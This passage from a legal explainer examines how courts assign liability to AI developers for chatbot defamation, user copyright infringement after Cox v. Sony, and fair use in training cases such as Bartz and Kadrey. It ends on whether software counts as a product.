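*Bouck* is still a weak precedent. The judge only assumed that Meta's tool had written the text, and in June he dismissed the case under a federal statute that bars certain state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy shares. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped write the false statements, but the same argument made the statute apply to their case.

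The wording of Section 230 favours the *Bouck* judge's view. Suppose a user's review on a restaurant site falsely accuses the chef of theft. The site can host the review without liability. If the site's AI repeats the accusation in a summary, the company can at least argue that a user provided the information. But if the summary includes a claim that the chef poisoned a guest, and no reviewer made such a claim, it is hard to identify a provider other than the company.

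A related argument is that a chatbot only rearranges words from its training data. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, answers on The Volokh Conspiracy that he would be responsible for a libel even if he copied each word from a different web page. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, told Gizmodo that it does not protect what chatbots generate, though judges give little weight to what a legislator says about a statute decades later. But Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) argues that generative AI is not different enough from the algorithms the statute already covers to need separate treatment.

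A German court, which is not bound by Section 230, reached a conclusion similar to the one in *Bouck*. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to a July 2026 Techdirt article, the regional court in Munich treated the summaries as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. The court noted that none of the linked sources made the false connections. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is challenging the ruling.

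On August 10 the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued, according to Techdirt. A company that loses an early argument about the statute will therefore usually have to wait until the case ends, which may take years, before it can appeal.

Courts have so far agreed more about whose words these are than about what the company should have done. In *Moffatt*, *Bouck* and the Munich case, they treated the words as the company's own, at least provisionally. A developer's lawyer should plan on the assumption that other courts will do the same. Advising on how much a warning helps, or on what a developer must do after a complaint, is much harder.

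### Who gains by checking?

The rules differ greatly in how they treat a company that checks the words on its service.

| Rule | What can make the company liable | Effect of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher or distributor, as in *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* | Editing, or knowing about the libel | Can make a distributor into a publisher |
| Section 230, as in *Zeran* | Almost nothing, if users wrote the words | Little legal effect |
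| Material contribution, as in *Roommates.com* | Helping to make the content unlawful | Deleting is safe, but rewriting may not be |
| The *Delfi* factors | Leaving clearly unlawful comments online | Counts in the company's favour |
| Negligence, as in *Moffatt* and *Walters* | Failing to take reasonable care | Counts in the company's favour |
| Actual malice, as in *Starbuck* | Knowing of a falsehood, or recklessly ignoring the risk of one | Helps if the company acts on what it finds, but can hurt if it does not |

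Negligence law gives developers the most direct reason to test what a chatbot tells people, since a court can compare their precautions with those of a careful company. *Walters* shows how this could work, because OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped it win. But its warnings also helped, and they cost almost nothing. A newspaper cannot escape liability by printing a notice that some of its stories may be false. If a warning were always enough for a chatbot, its developer would have little reason to do the expensive work of reducing errors.

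If a company becomes liable once someone complains, it has a reason to act, but it may act crudely. It can delete a user's post, but a chatbot may repeat the same falsehood in different words, so the quickest solution is to block the person's name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to produce certain names. One belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison. Such a filter prevents the libel, but it also blocks accurate information about the person and anyone else with the same name.

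Automated checking raises a version of Prodigy's problem. Meta told the judge in *Bouck* that software had reviewed the advertisements, so no employee had seen how suspicious they looked. He found the argument "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then plead ignorance. Goldman's blog objects that the judge barely considered when a company knows what its software has processed. If courts treat a company as knowing everything its software scans, a developer that uses one model to check all of another's output and misses a libel could be worse off under an actual-malice test than one that never checked.

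## Is a supplier liable for misuse it knows about?

A company's knowledge also matters when someone uses its product to break the law. A shop that sells a crowbar is not responsible for a burglary, but it may be if the buyer names the house he plans to rob. Lawyers call responsibility for someone else's wrong "secondary liability". American courts have developed much of this law for technology companies in copyright cases, because Section 230 does not protect them from intellectual property claims.

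Unlike the patent statute, the US copyright statute has no express rule about people who help others to infringe (Crouch, 2026, *Knowledge Isn't Enough*). Judges therefore borrowed from patent law and the general law of civil wrongs to create two kinds of liability. Contributory liability applies to someone who helps or encourages an infringer. Vicarious liability applies to someone who can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, such as the owner of a dance hall whose band plays songs without a licence.

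### From video recorders to file sharing

Film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder, because some buyers used it to copy the studios' programmes. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. The Court borrowed a patent rule under which the seller of an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses is not liable when buyers use it to infringe. People mostly used the Betamax to record a programme and watch it later, which the majority considered fair use.

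The rule made sense for Sony's recorders because, after a sale, Sony could not tell what the customer recorded or take the recorder back. An online service stays in contact with its customers, so it can receive complaints and often stop the misuse.

*Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995) was an early case about that difference. A former Scientology minister posted the church's texts to an online discussion group, and organisations linked to the church complained to Netcom, an internet provider that carried the posts. A federal trial judge in California held that Netcom had not itself infringed, because its system automatically copied whatever users posted. But he denied it summary judgment on the claim that it had contributed to the minister's infringement. Netcom could be liable for failing to act if it knew or should have known about the infringement and could have taken simple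 measures to stop it.

The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to Napster in 2001. Napster's users swapped music files directly between their computers but found them through an index on the company's servers. The court accepted that the system had lawful uses and did not treat its design alone as grounds for liability. It upheld most of a preliminary injunction because record companies had told Napster about specific infringing files that it could have blocked. Napster shut down its file-sharing service later that year.

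The next file-sharing programs had no central index, so their makers knew less about infringement and had less control over it. That weakened the legal case against them without reducing piracy. The Ninth Circuit ruled for two of these companies, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). The Court adopted a second rule from patent law, under which anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for what users do with it. The companies had courted former Napster users, made no effort to filter out copyrighted files, and earned more from advertising the more people used the software. The Court added in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough by itself to make a company liable.

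Lower courts meanwhile kept using a broader test from a 1971 case about concert promotion. That test made people liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it.

### Six factors from a burglary

Outside copyright, the general law of aiding and abetting covers people who help others do wrong. The Supreme Court examined it after a gunman for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to international terrorism. The family argued that the companies knew ISIS used their services, that their algorithms promoted its posts, and that they removed too few of its accounts.

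Congress had told courts to look to *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman had handled the paperwork for her partner's burglaries. He killed a homeowner during a break-in, and an appeals court held her liable for the death. It listed six factors:

- the nature of the wrong
- the amount of help
- whether the defendant was present
- the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer
- the defendant's state of mind
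- how long the help lasted

The Ninth Circuit applied these factors and let the family's claim proceed. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Thomas wrote that the factors help a judge answer an older common-law question, whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part in the wrong in order to help it succeed. He said courts should not treat the list as an inflexible code. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and their connection with the attack was remote.

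Two courts reached opposite results using the same list, which supports Scalia's doubts about balancing. But "culpably" is also vague, and *Taamneh* is easiest to apply when the supplier treats everyone alike and has no particular wrongdoer in mind.

### A billion-dollar verdict

Cox Communications supplied internet access to about six million subscribers. Record companies hired the firm MarkMonitor to trace illegal file sharing to particular connections. According to the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in roughly two years.

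Cox warned a subscriber after the second infringement notice, suspended service after further notices, and could close the account after 13. It closed only 32 accounts for infringement during the period, but cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills. The record companies also had messages in which employees put revenue ahead of acting on the notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that the notices identified.

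A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 each. The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. It upheld the contributory claim, reasoning that a supplier is culpable if it provides a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe. It also ordered a new decision on damages.

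On March 25, 2026, all nine justices ruled for Cox. Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a supplier is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

1. Inducement: the supplier actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as in *Grokster*.
2. Tailoring: the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. The Betamax did not meet this description.

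Knowing about infringement does not by itself make a supplier liable, even if the supplier does little to stop it. Cox, an internet provider, had discouraged piracy by sending warnings and closing accounts, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

The record companies had a good counter-argument from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which gives internet providers a "safe harbor" from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. They argued that Congress would have had little reason to offer this protection if providers faced no liability for serving repeat infringers. Thomas answered that the act creates defences but no new liability, and that under its terms a provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbor does not count against its other defences.

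### Two ways to extend the same cases

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule far too narrow. She pointed out that the Court in *Grokster* had expressly left room for other common-law rules. Both of Thomas's definitions relied on Justice Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster*, which only two other justices had joined.

She would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted its users. That requires intending to help them infringe, but a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it. Cox knew much less, because a notice identified only a connection, which could belong to a family, a hospital or a smaller internet provider with thousands of customers, and Cox could not tell who had downloaded the music. She compared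 Cox to the gun makers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), who knew that some dealers supplied drug cartels but, on Mexico's allegations, not which ones.

Neither opinion contains a new test for internet providers. Thomas treated the earlier cases as a complete list of the ways to prove intent, while Sotomayor treated them as examples of a wider principle. She had the better reading of *Grokster*, and Thomas barely addressed the passage she relied on. But he could point to three precedents, the oldest from 1911, in which the Court refused to base liability on knowledge alone. The earlier cases can therefore support either a narrow rule or a flexible one.

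Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority in this decision also seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than fifty years. Conventional legal advice based on that test in 2025 would have been wrong within a year.

### Forty reports about one customer

Suppose a developer sells access to an image model. One customer, a print shop with a single owner, uses it to make close copies of an illustrator's pictures, which it sells. Over three months the illustrator sends the developer 40 reports, each with the account name and samples. The developer's staff confirm that the reports are accurate but keep the account open because the shop pays well. The model has millions of ordinary uses, and the developer has never promoted it for copying. Assume the print shop is the direct infringer.

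Under the Fourth Circuit's view, the illustrator has a strong claim because the developer keeps supplying someone it knows will infringe. Under the majority's rule she loses, because the 40 reports prove only that the developer knew, and more reports would not change that. The outcome is less certain under Sotomayor's approach. Unlike Cox, the developer knows exactly who is infringing, so a jury might infer that it meant to help. But the developer offers the print shop the same service as everyone else, and Sotomayor accepted that indifference is not enough for liability.

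Small changes to the facts can matter more than the number of reports.

| Facts | Fourth Circuit | *Cox* majority | Sotomayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Probably liable | Not liable | Uncertain |
| The account belongs to a reseller, and the developer cannot tell which of its thousands of users is copying | Probably liable if more copying is nearly certain | Not liable | Probably not liable |
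| A salesperson teaches the print shop how to copy the pictures | Liable | Probably liable for inducement | Probably liable |
| The developer builds a tool that can only copy these pictures | Liable | Probably liable for tailoring | Probably liable |

The illustrator could also try a vicarious liability claim, which the Supreme Court did not consider in *Cox*. A developer that charges for each image earns more when the print shop infringes more, and it can close the account. That is a closer connection than Cox had with its subscribers' piracy, though she might also have to show that the ability to infringe attracted the customer.

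### What happens to the warnings?

The narrow rule is easy for the supplier of a general-purpose service to follow. The supplier does not have to judge thousands of accusations, or cut off a whole household because one person downloaded some songs. The rule also removes the incentive to avoid looking for misuse, which worried the judges in *Zeran*, the AOL case. Under *Cox*, a company can investigate a report without producing evidence against itself, at least for contributory copyright liability.

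But a provider can also confirm that a report is true and do nothing. In Sotomayor's example, a customer tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because his last provider cut him off after years of piracy, and the new provider can sell him one without fear of liability. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would no longer have any effect under Cox's reading of the law.

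Lawyers disagree about how many companies will take advantage of this. An article on Mondaq suggests that some providers may enforce their policies less. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most will keep following the safe-harbor rules. Providers have some reason to do so, because other copyright claims remain possible and Cox's record of warnings helped it show that it had not encouraged piracy. Cox was not very strict under the older law either. It closed 32 accounts at a time when the safe harbor already required a policy on repeat infringers. The billion-dollar verdict came years later and may have worried other providers more.

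British law separates the duty to act from liability for damages. The High Court can order an internet provider that knows about infringement to block access to a website, without finding that the provider did anything wrong. In 2011 it made such an order against BT over a piracy site called Newzbin2. A provider that has been warned about infringement can therefore be made to act without the threat of ruinous damages, but the copyright owner has to go to court to get the order.

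### AI companies after Cox

*Cox* quickly weakened claims that an AI company is liable for what its users do because it knew about it. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let newspapers pursue a claim against OpenAI over infringement by ChatGPT users. He relied partly on examples of infringing output and on widely publicised infringement by people using AI. The newspapers gave up that claim after *Cox*, and Stein dismissed it permanently in an order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). He also refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints.

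Claims based on a company's specific acts have fared better. Film studios sued MiniMax, whose Hailuo service makes images and short videos from written prompts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the studios alleged that MiniMax advertised the service with their superheroes and paid Instagram users to do the same. In May a federal judge in California held that these allegations were enough to plead inducement.

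Authors suing the chip maker NVIDIA allege that its software toolkit for building language models came with scripts that downloaded The Pile, a dataset that included about 196,640 pirated books. NVIDIA (2026) argued that the scripts were optional and that it had never promoted them as a way to get copyrighted books. Judge Jon Tigar let the claim proceed on both *Cox* routes, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). He held that advertising is only one example of inducement, so distributing code to fetch the books could be another. For tailoring, he looked at the scripts rather than the whole toolkit, because the authors alleged that the scripts' only purpose was to speed up infringement.

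Whether a court considers the whole toolkit or only part of it could decide the case, because almost any toolkit has lawful uses, while a small enough part may have none. Similarly, the result of the *Altai* test can depend on how generally a program is described. The authors who sued may also struggle to prove their allegation, because The Pile contains a lot besides books, including Wikipedia articles.

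By contrast, the publishers of Eminem's songs lost their contributory infringement claim against Meta at the pleading stage, over tools that let people add music to Facebook and Instagram posts. The judge held that encouraging people to use features with substantial lawful uses is different from encouraging infringement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The image-generation company Midjourney has also relied on *Cox* in seeking judgment against Disney and Warner Bros. In August it argued that the studios had not shown that it clearly and affirmatively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

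One judge has nearly restored the knowledge test. Six days after *Cox*, a federal trial judge in California let a photographer sue Twitter for ignoring takedown requests about 111 works. She distinguished the case from *Cox* in a footnote, reasoning that Twitter had specific notice and had done nothing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) treats the ruling as a sign that companies with active compliance programmes are safer.

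*Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, is more sceptical. It notes that Cox had also received many notices, and suggests that the judge had mostly written her opinion before the Supreme Court ruled. The footnote is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement that knowing about infringement and doing too little about it is not enough for liability. But the judge also held that ignoring the requests could make Twitter a direct infringer, and *Cox* does not address direct infringement. In June another California judge rejected a similar argument against YouTube.

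### Outside copyright

*Cox* interprets the Copyright Act, so it does not control a claim that an AI company helped a customer commit fraud or harassment. A court would usually apply the law of aiding and abetting to such a claim. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* are likely to be influential, but state courts can define aiding and abetting differently under their own common law. A victim might also sue over the product's defective design, a claim that does not depend on secondary liability.

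In the same term, the Supreme Court also narrowed secondary liability for patent infringement in a case involving the drug company Hikma. Trademark law still has an older and potentially broader rule, according to Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights*. Under *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a case about generic drugs that looked like a branded one, a supplier can be liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark.

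That is close to the rule the Fourth Circuit applied to Cox. If the print shop had used the image model to make counterfeit brand labels, 40 accurate reports from the brand's owner could have been enough to make the developer liable.

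## What happened when courts applied fair use to software and AI training?

AI companies also face copyright claims for copying millions of works to train their models. Their main defence is fair use, the old multi-factor test in the copyright statute. Courts have applied it to phone software, chatbots and a legal search engine without writing a new test.

### The four factors

The statute lists four things for judges to consider:

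1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges mostly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new and has a different purpose from the original.
2. The nature of the copied work. A novel gets more protection than a computer program.
3. How much the copier took.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

In practice, courts give the factors unequal weight. In 1985 the Supreme Court called the fourth, market harm, the most important, while the second, the nature of the copied work, rarely matters. The third, the amount copied, largely depends on the first, the purpose of the use, since a good enough purpose can justify copying an entire work. Most disputes therefore depend mainly on purpose and market harm.

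Market harm counts against fair use only when people use the copy as a substitute for the original. A critic who quotes a few lines of a novel is therefore usually protected by fair use, even if the review ruins the novel's sales, while a website that gives away the whole novel usually isn't. The fair use factors help least when a copier has a valuable new purpose but also takes customers from the original.

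### Eleven years of Google v. Oracle

The Java programming language comes with thousands of ready-made routines. To find the larger of two numbers, for example, a programmer can type a short name such as "max" to run existing code. Google wrote most of the code that carries out these routines in its Android phone system. But it copied about 11,500 lines that name and organise them, so that programmers could use commands they already knew. Oracle, which had bought Java's maker, sued Google in 2010 and later sought as much as $9 billion.

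| Year | Who decided | Decision | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A jury, then Judge William Alsup | The jury could not agree on fair use, and Alsup held that copyright did not protect the interfaces at all | Google |
| 2014 | Federal Circuit | Copyright did protect them, so another jury had to consider fair use | Oracle |
| 2016 | A second jury | The use was fair | Google |
| 2018 | Federal Circuit | The use was not fair | Oracle |
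| 2021 | Supreme Court, by six votes to two | The use was fair | Google |

Only some of these conflicting rulings count against the fair use test, because the 2012 and 2014 decisions depended on whether copyright covered the interfaces, the question that divided courts using *Altai*. But the Federal Circuit in 2018 and the Supreme Court in 2021 disagreed about three of the four fair use factors, even though they had the same trial record.

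| Factor | Federal Circuit (2018) | Supreme Court (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against Google, because the lines did the same job on phones as on other computers | For Google, because it used them to build a new platform for programmers |
| Nature of the work | For Google, but not very important | For Google, because these lines were further from the core of copyright than most code |
| Amount | Neutral at best, because Google took far more than it needed to write in Java | For Google, because it took 0.4% of the code and needed it to attract programmers |
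| Market | Against Google, because Android competed with Java and closed off future licences | For Google, because Java's maker was badly placed to succeed in smartphones |

Much of the disagreement came from how the judges described Google's purpose. It could accurately be described as making Java's commands work, which is an old purpose, or as building a smartphone platform, which is a new one. The statute does not specify which description judges should use.

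### Two rulings about books, two days apart

On June 23, 2025, Alsup, who had presided over both Google trials, decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* in the Northern District of California. Three authors had sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which its contractors cut up, scanned and threw away. Anthropic kept the files from both sources in a permanent library and trained its models on selections from that library.

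On June 25, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), also in the Northern District of California. Both judges ruled at summary judgment. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books, but found that publishers generally did not hold the rights it needed. It then trained its Llama models on books from pirate collections. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued.

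| Factor | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Anthropic on training and on scanning bought books; for the authors on the pirated library | For Meta, on both training and downloading |
| Nature of the work | For the authors | For the authors, but not very important |
| Amount | For Anthropic on training and scanning; for the authors on the pirated library | For Meta |
| Market | For Anthropic on training and neutral on scanning; for the authors on the pirated library | For Meta, because the authors lacked evidence |
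| Result | Training and scanning were fair, but the pirated library was not | Copying the thirteen authors' books for training was fair |

Both judges thought training was highly transformative, and that copying whole books was reasonable because models learn more from more text. They also agreed that authors cannot count lost fees for training licences as market harm. Otherwise every copyright owner would win the fourth factor, since anyone who relies on fair use has not paid for a licence.

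### Did it matter that the books were pirated?

Anthropic argued that downloading the books was just a step towards training. Alsup disagreed, because the company had kept pirated books in its library even after deciding never to train on them. He treated the library as a separate use, one that replaced purchases "copy for copy". He also doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it deleted the file straight after training, but he did not have to decide that.

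Chhabria judged the downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training. He thought calling them piracy assumed the answer, because the fair use test is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. Downloading from pirate sites could still have counted against Meta if it had helped those sites, for instance by bringing them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence that it did.

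The facts explain part of the difference. Anthropic wanted a general library that its engineers could use in other ways, while Meta seems to have downloaded books only to train on them or to test whether they were worth training on. But the judges also disagreed about the law. If a developer pirates a novel, trains on it and deletes it the next day, Alsup would probably call the download infringement, while Chhabria would probably excuse it unless the author proved serious market harm.

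Judges Alsup and Chhabria came to opposite conclusions about downloading, even though both cited the same Supreme Court decision. In that 2023 case, about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, the Court said that courts should consider each use of a work separately.

### Do competing books count as harm?

The authors suing Anthropic also argued that its models would produce a flood of books competing with theirs. Alsup assumed this was true but thought the argument was no different from complaining that schools teach children to write well. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

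Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy", because one person with a language model can produce countless books with very little effort. He thought people would still buy Agatha Christie's novels, but a flood of AI-written mysteries might stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He expected this argument, which he called market dilution, to win many future cases.

The argument failed in this case because the authors had barely developed it. They needed evidence that Llama could write books that readers would buy instead of theirs, and that training on copyrighted books made Llama meaningfully better at writing them. The last point is especially hard to prove because it requires a comparison with a model trained only on other text. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3.

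Both judges found that training was fair, but their decisions are less consistent than those results suggest. In the ruling for Meta, the judge wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in most cases, though those remarks are not binding. In July 2025, whether a developer could safely train on romance novels depended on the judge and on the strength of the authors' economic evidence.

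### What did the uncertainty cost?

Alsup ordered a trial over Anthropic's pirated library and then let the authors sue on behalf of the owners of roughly half a million books. Copyright owners can seek damages without proving a loss, normally $750 to $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For half a million books, the total could range from $375 million to $75 billion.

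Anthropic settled in August 2025 for around $1.5 billion, which covered only its past liability for pirated works, according to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. That is about $3,000 a book, four times the usual minimum. A court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

The uncertainty of the fair use test explains only part of this price. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of persuading an appeals court that its downloads were fair, and expects to pay $10,000 a book, or $5 billion in total, if it loses. Its expected loss is 30% of $5 billion, or $1.5 billion. It would probably settle even though it expected to win, because the worst outcomes could ruin it. Without such a huge range of possible damages, the same doubt about fair use would have cost much less.

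Meta had used some of the same pirate collections, but under Chhabria's ruling it owed the thirteen authors nothing for copying their books. Meta still faced a claim that it had shared pirated files while downloading them. The ruling did not stop other authors from suing, because the thirteen had sued only for themselves.

The settlement ended the California case before the Ninth Circuit could say which judge was right about piracy.

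### The first appeals court to rule

The first appellate decision involved a simpler kind of AI, a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, the start-up Ross Intelligence hired a company to write about 25,000 memos, each containing a question and several passages rated for how well they answered it. The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters.

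The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, refused to grant Thomson Reuters summary judgment in 2023 but reversed that ruling in February 2025, as Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) recounts. He found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that he had first left market harm to a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Ross competed with Westlaw, and later became convinced that it did. According to Jenner & Block, he decided that the remaining disputes were about how to apply the law, not about the facts.

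In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025) finds the 2025 ruling thinly explained. In earlier cases about book search and plagiarism checking, courts had accepted copying that users of the finished service never saw. Sag notes that Bibas distinguished those cases mainly by saying that Ross, like Westlaw, helped people find court opinions.

On appeal, Ross's lawyer relied on a decision from that April, in which the same court found that a website was likely to win on fair use. Reed Smith explains that the site had published technical standards that had become law. A transcript from the Third Circuit (2026) shows that the lawyer had hardly begun to describe Ross's product when Judge Restrepo asked about the fourth factor.

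The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and quoted *Whelan*, the 1986 decision about the dental laboratory's program, on applying old copyright principles to new technology. Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and had set out to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross's advertisements compared the two products, and some law firms had switched.

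The Third Circuit's ruling for Thomson Reuters was the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. No other federal appeals court appears to have ruled on the question by early December 2026. Ross had been out of business for years by the time of the ruling. It closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

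It is unclear how much the decision will affect chatbots. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative and only returned existing passages. In the case against Anthropic, Alsup had already used that difference to distinguish Bibas's ruling. Mills reads the appeal decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. That reading would put the Third Circuit in conflict with both California judges, but it goes further than the opinion's own summary, which rests on Ross's similar purpose and direct competition. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, also expects the ruling to matter for chatbots.

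### Why do the judges disagree?

The fair use factors seem to cause most of the disagreement. In Oracle's case, the Federal Circuit and the Supreme Court reached opposite answers on the same facts. Judge Bibas also reached two different answers in his own case. This record fits Scalia's complaint about balancing tests well.

New facts matter most to the question of market dilution. Earlier copying tools could not produce millions of competing books, so judges had little reason to decide whether the fourth fair use factor covers that kind of harm. An appeals court could settle this question for its region, and it could also decide whether downloading a pirated copy is a separate use. Such rulings would help, but the next technology would probably raise a new question about how to describe its purpose.

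Courts could make the test more predictable without replacing it. For example, an appeals court could hold that a developer must start with a lawfully acquired copy whenever one is for sale. Kaplow would expect the law to develop this way, with firm rules added within an old standard once disputes became common. The rule might still be unfair to a researcher who downloads from pirate sites in order to study them, which Chhabria said would almost certainly be fair use.

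### Paying for data and making AI safer

These cases are mostly about who gets paid for training data and where developers get it, so they affect safety only indirectly. Training a model on purchased books instead of pirated copies of the same books doesn't make it less likely to give dangerous advice.

The part of these cases most relevant to AI safety is how much a model repeats from its training data. Anthropic had software that stopped Claude from giving users copies of the authors' books. Meta had trained Llama not to recite its training data, and its expert could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. These precautions helped both companies on the question of market harm, which gives other developers a legal reason to adopt them. They may also make a model less likely to reveal private information from its training data.

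The threat of liability can also change how companies get their data before a judge rules. Anthropic had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books for legal reasons, and it started buying printed ones in 2024, more than a year before Alsup's decision. But it kept the pirated files and later paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over them.

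## Is an app or a chatbot a product?

Copyright cases can cost an AI company a lot of money, but they have little to do with whether its system hurts anyone. Families who blame an app or a chatbot for an injury or a death usually rely on negligence and product liability, the law that Cardozo extended to cars in MacPherson v. Buick. American judges have disagreed about whether an app is a product, as a car obviously is.

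### What does the label change?

In a negligence case the plaintiff has to show that the company did not take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In a product liability case the jury instead judges the thing the company sold, which can be defective in three ways. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plans, like the bad wheel on MacPherson's car. A design defect is in the plans themselves, so every copy has it. The third kind is a failure to warn of a danger that users would not notice. Copies of a program are normally identical, so claims about software nearly always concern design or warnings.

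Courts usually judge a design by comparing it with a safer one, which brings product liability close to negligence. Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later expressed the comparison as a formula. A precaution is worth taking if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

Suppose a companion chatbot causes serious injuries to 12 teenage users a year. A system that detects a crisis and brings in a human would halve that number and cost $2 million a year. If a jury values each injury at $1 million, the system would prevent $6 million of harm a year for $2 million. Leaving it out would be careless, and the design without it would probably be defective too. If the system cost $10 million a year, the developer would have a good defence to claims of both negligence and defective design.

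Plaintiffs still care about the label, for reasons that have more to do with proof than with principle.

| | Negligence | Strict liability for a defective design |
|---|---|---|
| What the jury judges | The company's conduct | The product |
| Who must prove whether a safer design was worth its cost | The plaintiff | In California, often the company; in many other states, the plaintiff |
| Whether a seller that took every care can be liable | No | Often yes |

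California's rule comes from *Barker v. Lull* (1978), a case about a construction loader. The rule also lets a plaintiff win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In the chatbot example, only the developer has good figures on injuries and costs, so it matters a great deal who has to produce them.

### Mushrooms and horseradish

The leading American precedent on whether information is a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, and the Ninth Circuit upheld summary judgment against them. The judges accepted that a book's paper and binding are a product but held that the ideas and expression in it are not. They worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas.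 The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its authors' work.

The mushroom hunters reasonably pointed out that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products when pilots relied on mistaken ones and crashed. The Ninth Circuit answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product. The judges did not need that remark to decide the case, but later plaintiffs could quote it.

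Seven years later the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published a definition that many courts use. A product is "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, can count if they are distributed and used in a way similar enough to tangible property, but services cannot. Judges who apply this definition in effect have to reason by analogy, with little guidance on which analogy to choose.

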